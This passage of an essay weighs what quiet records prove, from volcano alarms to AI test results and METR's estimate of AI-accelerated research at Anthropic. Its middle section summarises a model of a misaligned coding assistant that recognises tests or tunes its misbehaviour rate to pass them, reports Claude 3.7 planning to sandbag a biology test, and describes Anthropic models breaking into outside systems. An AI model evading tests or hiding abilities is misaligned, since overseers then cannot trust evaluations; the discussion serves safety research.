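The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply *Rock is Strong*, blames the queen because she asked for warnings but rewarded reassurance, so the scholars reassured her. He also doubts that simple rules are right 99.9% of the time in most of the cases Alexander describes. A futurist who gives every big change a probability near zero will score terribly as soon as one of them happens. He does defend ignoring some warnings. If an alarm means only a 2% chance of a hurricane, and people would react by cancelling every voyage, a town may be better off without the alarm. He accepts that this calculation changes greatly if the hurricane could kill everyone.

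A former lifeguard commented that 99.9% would be a terrible record in his old job. He checked the pool every 15 to 30 seconds and estimated that somebody was drowning on about one check in 100,000. Several swimmers would have died if he had relied on a rock labelled "nobody is drowning", even though the label would have been right on 99.999% of checks.

Mowshowitz advises the queen to keep track of how often the alarm should sound, and to become suspicious if it doesn't. With honest scholars like the one above, the chance of sixty years without an alarm is less than 5%, so after that long she should suspect that nobody is looking. She could also set up three departments that don't talk to each other, and punish the one that stays silent when the other two warn her. Or she could have someone dump something smelly beside the volcano and see who reports it. This last test directly measures the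 probability of detection, at least for signs that resemble the planted one.

### Dangers that can tell when someone is watching

Unlike a volcano, the saboteurs Earl Warren imagined would behave differently when watched. Volkswagen's diesel cars did too, because their software recognised an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes several cases of this kind. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges when people tested them, then started rejecting them months later, after an update. This can also happen without anyone intending it. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid ones that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate in certain periods. The organisms evolved to copy themselves quickly at all other times.

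Kovařík and colleagues analyse a simple model of an AI company testing a coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code, releases the assistant for 10,000 uses. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write insecure code in real use. An aligned assistant never writes insecure code.

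If a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random 1% of the time, the chance that it passes all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean record then makes the company almost certain that the assistant is aligned. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test, it behaves well in all of them and misbehaves afterwards. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay even however many tests the assistant passes.

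Suppose instead that the company makes its tests so realistic that the assistant can't tell them from real use, and can't remember having taken them. It then has to choose a single probability, p, of misbehaving on any task. If p is too high, the company will catch it, and if p is too low, it gains little from being released. If it gains nothing from secure work, its best choice is the value that maximises

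p × (1 − p)^1,000

which is 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. After a clean record, the probability that the assistant is misaligned is 27%.

More tests would not lower that 27%. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave about a tenth as often, so it would still have a 37% chance of passing. It would then write insecure code only about once in 10,000 uses. In this model, a longer clean record limits the damage but doesn't make the assistant any more likely to be aligned. The lower rate is of little help if one piece of insecure code could cause a catastrophe.

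The figures also depend heavily on the assistant's goals. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, an assistant that gains more than about a thousandth as much from secure work as from insecure work does best never to misbehave, because it would lose too much by failing a test.

They then consider an assistant that sometimes finds an unmistakable clue to whether it is in a test. If it expects to find clues in real use, it can behave well until one turns up, so testing is useless no matter how many tests the company runs. If clues turn up mainly in tests, the assistant can treat the lack of a clue as a sign that it is in real use, and misbehave. More tests can then help, because the company may catch it in a test that contains no clue.

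The last two rows of the table use clue rates chosen for illustration, and assume that the assistant gains nothing from secure work.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that it is misaligned, after a clean record | Average insecure answers in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
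| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Finds a clue in 1% of real uses and in no tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Finds a clue in all but 1 in 2,000 tests and in no real uses | 61% | 38% | 10,000 |

The assistants in the first and fourth rows would do the same amount of damage, but the tests would almost certainly catch the first and never catch the fourth.

All this assumes that the company can recognise insecure code. If the assistant can also do subtler harm that looks like honest work, a misaligned assistant will never simply behave well, and a clean record will not rule out such harm. Kovařík and colleagues stress that these are toy models and that applying their results directly to real systems would be a mistake.

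A model that can recognise tests can also hide its abilities, which is called sandbagging. Failing a test then no longer shows that the model lacks an ability, though passing still shows that it has one. In one case that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, took a biology test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers, then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics, and answered correctly. Its answers alone would not have revealed that it had considered cheating.

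Companies can also search records of what their models have already done. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the kinds of evidence it used. How much weight an absence deserves depends on how thorough the search was. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found all four again and no others as serious.

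Finding all four known incidents is a check on the scan, like the queen's planted smell, but four is a small number. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. The scan may also be more likely to miss kinds of incidents that nobody has seen yet.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its case for safety. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore gives little reassurance about more capable models, even if those models pass the same tests.

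## What the record shows about self-improving AI

François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Much of his case was that many systems already improve themselves and none has exploded. Yudkowsky replied passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute). He argued only that Chollet's arguments don't rule out an explosion, not that one will happen.

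Some of Chollet's examples never had a real chance of causing an intelligence explosion, so, like Caplan's high-IQ adults, they don't count as exposures. Chollet pointed out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but that was no reason to conclude that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

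Civilisation did have a chance to improve itself at an accelerating pace, because books, machines and science help people to produce better ones. Chollet thought this loop had run for a long time at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky cited a graph of world GDP to refute this, and over the long run Yudkowsky is right. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, world output little more than doubled in the first fifteen centuries AD, whereas it now doubles in about a generation. Growth stopped speeding up around the 1970s, probably in part because richer families had fewer children, so extra wealth no longer meant many more people to have ideas. AI could restore the link between wealth and ideas, because a company can spend extra money on running more copies of an AI.

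The history of science is partial evidence about how self-improving AI would progress. Chollet wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, although far more physicists were at work. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracies, which he didn't expect to hold back a single AI. He offered no evidence for this explanation, and people may simply make the easy discoveries first. Science is therefore evidence that extra research brings diminishing returns. But discoveries in physics don't directly produce more physicists, so this history doesn't show what happens when research produces more researchers.

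Chollet also listed factory robots that build better robots, empires that conquer more land, and investors who reinvest their profits. These are real feedback loops, but weak ones. An investor with twice as much money earns twice as much, so her wealth grows exponentially, but her percentage return stays the same. Yudkowsky objected that the neutrons in an atomic bomb also form a feedback loop. The loops Chollet listed turned out to be slow, but anyone could list fast ones.

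Chollet's remaining arguments relied less on absence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with Laplace's rule. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 73% of the time predicts better than the rule at first, but after a couple of hundred tosses the rule does nearly as well, and it would also do well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Neither approach would help if all sequences of tosses were equally likely, but the real world has patterns. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that a more general mind could quickly build a better one.

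Chollet thought that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that such an AI, like a person, could not build a greater one by itself. Yudkowsky replied that large groups can be inefficient, since the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. But chess suits a single mind unusually well, and AI research also needs chips and experiments.

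### How strong the feedback has to be

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the sceptic's case a firmer basis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim that growth will accelerate over a long period is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. He thinks growth should slow because good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. He adds that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in intelligence.

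Whether these obstacles prevent an explosion depends on their size. Suppose that AI does all the research on improving AI software, and that the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. They still have to share the same chips for experiments, so the pace of research may rise by less than a factor of two. Call that factor 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The next doubling of efficiency is also harder, and needs h times as much research as the last. The time it takes is therefore

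(time for the last doubling) × h / 2^a

If h is less than 2^a, each doubling takes less time than the one before; if h is greater, each doubling takes longer, even though AI is doing all the work.

Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that a is 0.5 and 2^a is 1.41. If each doubling needs 15% more research than the last and the first takes a year, the second takes under ten months and the third about eight. Any number of doublings would fit into a little over five years, though physical limits would end the series at some point. If each doubling instead needs 60% more research than the last, the second takes almost fourteen months and the third more than fifteen.

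The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But density doubled about twenty times in that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If AI software behaved like chips, a research workforce that doubled each time would easily keep up. Software may behave differently, though, and extra researchers might add little if experiments are the main constraint. An intelligence explosion therefore faces real obstacles but could still happen.

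This is also why a single speed-up can't settle the dispute. Researchers would need to measure whether each doubling takes less time than the last, while holding computing power fixed or correcting for its growth.

### What the two sides expected

In a 2022 exchange, Nate Soares of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what would come before any intelligence explosion. Soares expected abrupt changes at certain thresholds. He argued that natural selection improved primate brains fairly steadily until humans crossed some level that chimpanzees hadn't, and a different and much faster process took over. He thought similar shocks could happen again. On this view, a quiet period is nearly certain whether or not the danger is real, just as a dam with a weak seam holds while the water is below the seam.

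Soares thought the next shock could come from something other than self-improvement. He suspected that a huge, opaque neural network would be harder for AI to improve than a cleanly designed program, and that self-improvement might not matter until after the period of greatest danger. If today's AI completely failed to improve itself, that would be evidence against runaway self-improvement, but it would not refute his main worry, because he could still expect AI to become dangerously capable by other means.

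Christiano expected AI to speed up research slightly at first and greatly later. He saw no reason for AI to be unusually good at AI research compared with other skilled work, since programs that write code had learned to do it with much the same tools and styles as people. He therefore thought we could estimate the speed of a takeoff from the rate of progress while humans were still doing most of the research. If he is right, the lack of a speed-up becomes informative as soon as AI is doing a good deal of useful research, well before it does all of it.

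He asked Soares for predictions about the following five years, and pointed out that if they both made the same predictions, neither could later cite those years as evidence against the other. Soares said he could more easily predict the results of particular experiments than the progress of the whole field. That is understandable, but it made his view harder to test against what happened in those five years.

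Another participant gave a reason gradual progress might still bring sudden changes. A language model's average ability to predict text improves smoothly, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The first model able to combine papers from two fields might produce no useful ideas or five, with no model in between that produces one or two.

### A measured speed-up

As of December 2026, nobody has observed a runaway process, so premise 1 of the argument about self-improving machines is still true. But AI now measurably speeds up AI research, which is one of the precursors people said to look for. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

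Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

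The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80% implies that without AI's help, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers told them of "signs of life".

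Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Readers who accept METR's estimate are relying largely on its judgement.

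The redactions matter because the public can see little of such a process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. Outsiders were therefore unlikely to detect it, and their clean record would have been weak evidence against an acceleration even if Anthropic had been going much faster.

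Anthropic itself had been more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in an August document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the document put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing that American companies submit before selling shares to the public, that it "may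 imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it. This was a well-informed company's forecast, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Cotra argues that researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Progress also comes from more training compute, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast. Experiments also limit how quickly researchers can find improvements. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software figure, or four to nine times. Ideas then run out faster too, so she puts the labour speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

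Yudkowsky made a similar guess in his reply to Chollet. He suggested that speeding up AI researchers' brains by a factor of 1,000 might make progress 50 times as fast. Cotra's square-root rule would give a factor of about 32. Nobody has tested either guess at anything like that speed, so their agreement is no reason to trust them, but both imply that experiments slow research down a good deal without stopping it.

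### Other reasons for the speed-up

Progress at Anthropic might have sped up for a reason that won't recur, a LessWrong user argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems at length. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount about a year later, and its pace looks roughly steady before and after the change. Perhaps Anthropic began using the same training method on a large scale later than OpenAI did.

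This explanation fits METR's lower estimate for all developers quite well, and the public evidence can't rule it out. METR saw private evidence that AI was now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted it. So someone who trusts METR should give this explanation less weight than they would from the public graphs alone.

OpenAI has published a different measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text, and loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does so. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants developers to use the measure for shared safety standards. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156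 a year since then, seven times as fast.

That comparison makes the change look more unusual than it is. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. That drop of 0.08 is more than three years' progress at the slower rate, but it had already happened by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Most of the fall before 2026 therefore seems to have come at the start, followed by a long stall.

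gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply all that work and use the extra computing power that had become available in the meantime. The user gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

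Loss also measures only part of what a model can do, so a sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean a sevenfold change in progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The broader capability scores don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis for this difference, which is that models vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

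The faster rate may still matter a great deal. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to that range would take around five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. If OpenAI is right, a smooth fall in loss can bring sudden changes in ability, which gives some support to people who expect thresholds.

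### Three hypotheses

Suppose one of three hypotheses is true. In the first row of the table below, AI gives research an occasional boost, but harder problems soon cancel it out. In the second, feedback grows with AI's abilities, so small speed-ups come before large ones. In the last, feedback stays weak until AI crosses some threshold, then becomes strong within months. The likelihoods are illustrative, and the last column starts from a probability of one in three for each hypothesis.

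| Hypothesis | Chance of no clear speed-up before 2024 | Chance of roughly a doubling by late 2026 | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting feedback | 95% | 15% | 18% |
| Gradual feedback | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| Sudden feedback past a threshold | 95% | 20% | 23% |

By itself, the quiet record before 2024 would change the probabilities only from 33% each to about 35%, 30% and 35%, because AI did little research in those years and so they contained few exposures. Most of the change comes from the speed-up since then, which was much more likely under gradual feedback than under the alternatives.

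The result depends on how likely the speed-up would be if AI didn't cause it. If nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible enough to raise that likelihood from 15% to 40%, the probability of no lasting feedback rises to 36%, and the probability of gradual feedback falls to 46%. Anthropic's redactions leave outsiders unsure about the 15% figure, which is one of the most important numbers in the table.

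Someone who expects a threshold may object that a modest speed-up could still come first. If we raise the 20% chance of a doubling under this view to 60%, the probability of sudden feedback becomes 48%. But a person who said in 2022 that things would very probably stay quiet right up to the threshold can't now say that a doubling was 60% likely all along, because those probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

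Gradual feedback is not necessarily safe. It may fade out, settle at a steady pace or run away, depending on how h compares with 2^a. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the evidence has persuaded him that better AI supplies much more research labour than he had thought. It has changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, because a doubling of speed is compatible with a limit at several times today's pace. He also thinks extra research brings somewhat more progress than he expected. He calls the evidence for accelerating progress definite but not overwhelming, and says it "could still go either way".

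Davidson also has an argument for people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If AI added little labour, then the same amount of research has been producing more progress than before, unless other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, grew faster. That higher return on research would make a future explosion more likely once AI does supply the labour. It's a good argument, but a single successful training method could raise the return for a year or two without keeping it high.

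Some forecasts were too low, which is the more worrying kind of error. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, though its lowest alternative estimates are not. Anyone who expected gradual feedback should take this as some evidence that the feedback is stronger than they thought.

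### Could anything count against the danger?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate work, object that people can't test a view if no absence of disaster ever counts against it. The objection is fair against anyone who says their theory predicted every quiet year, whatever the state of AI at the time.

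Being untested doesn't make the view false, since Haggstrom's claim about nitric acid was untested too. People who expect AI to remain safe above a threshold can't check this while AI is below it either. A harder problem is that the decisive test of a predicted catastrophe could be the catastrophe itself. This is a good reason to look for evidence earlier, but both sides still need to provide some.

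People who expect a threshold should therefore say where they think it is. Suppose someone predicts that once AI can do the whole job of the best AI researchers, and a company runs many copies of it, there is a 90% chance of an intelligence explosion within a year. If a year passes after that point with only steady progress, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and they should lower a 50% probability of the danger to 9%. They may then decide that the real threshold is higher, but they should give the adjusted theory a lower prior.

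Cotra makes a claim that people can test sooner. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, though she doesn't present this as a firm forecast. If progress in November 2027 is only about twice as fast as it was before October 2025, anyone who took the extrapolation seriously should conclude that the feedback is weaker than it implied. If AI is doing far more of the research by then, the same result would also be strong evidence for the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes.

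Sceptics should also say in advance what would change their minds. A sceptic who thinks that new ideas will become hard enough to find to offset AI's help should expect progress to slow towards its old rate. It would count heavily against that view if several developers' progress kept accelerating through 2027 without faster growth in computing power, and if each doubling of software efficiency took less time than the last. A sceptic who dismissed this as just another useful training method, and then said the same about the next one, would be making the mistake that Barnett and his colleagues complain about.

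Christiano's expectation that slight speed-ups will come before great ones would also be wrong if AI research went from twice its old pace to fifty times that pace within a few weeks, with nothing in between. People outside the companies could tell whether this had happened only if developers published their measurements, including those for unreleased models, often enough to show any steps in between.
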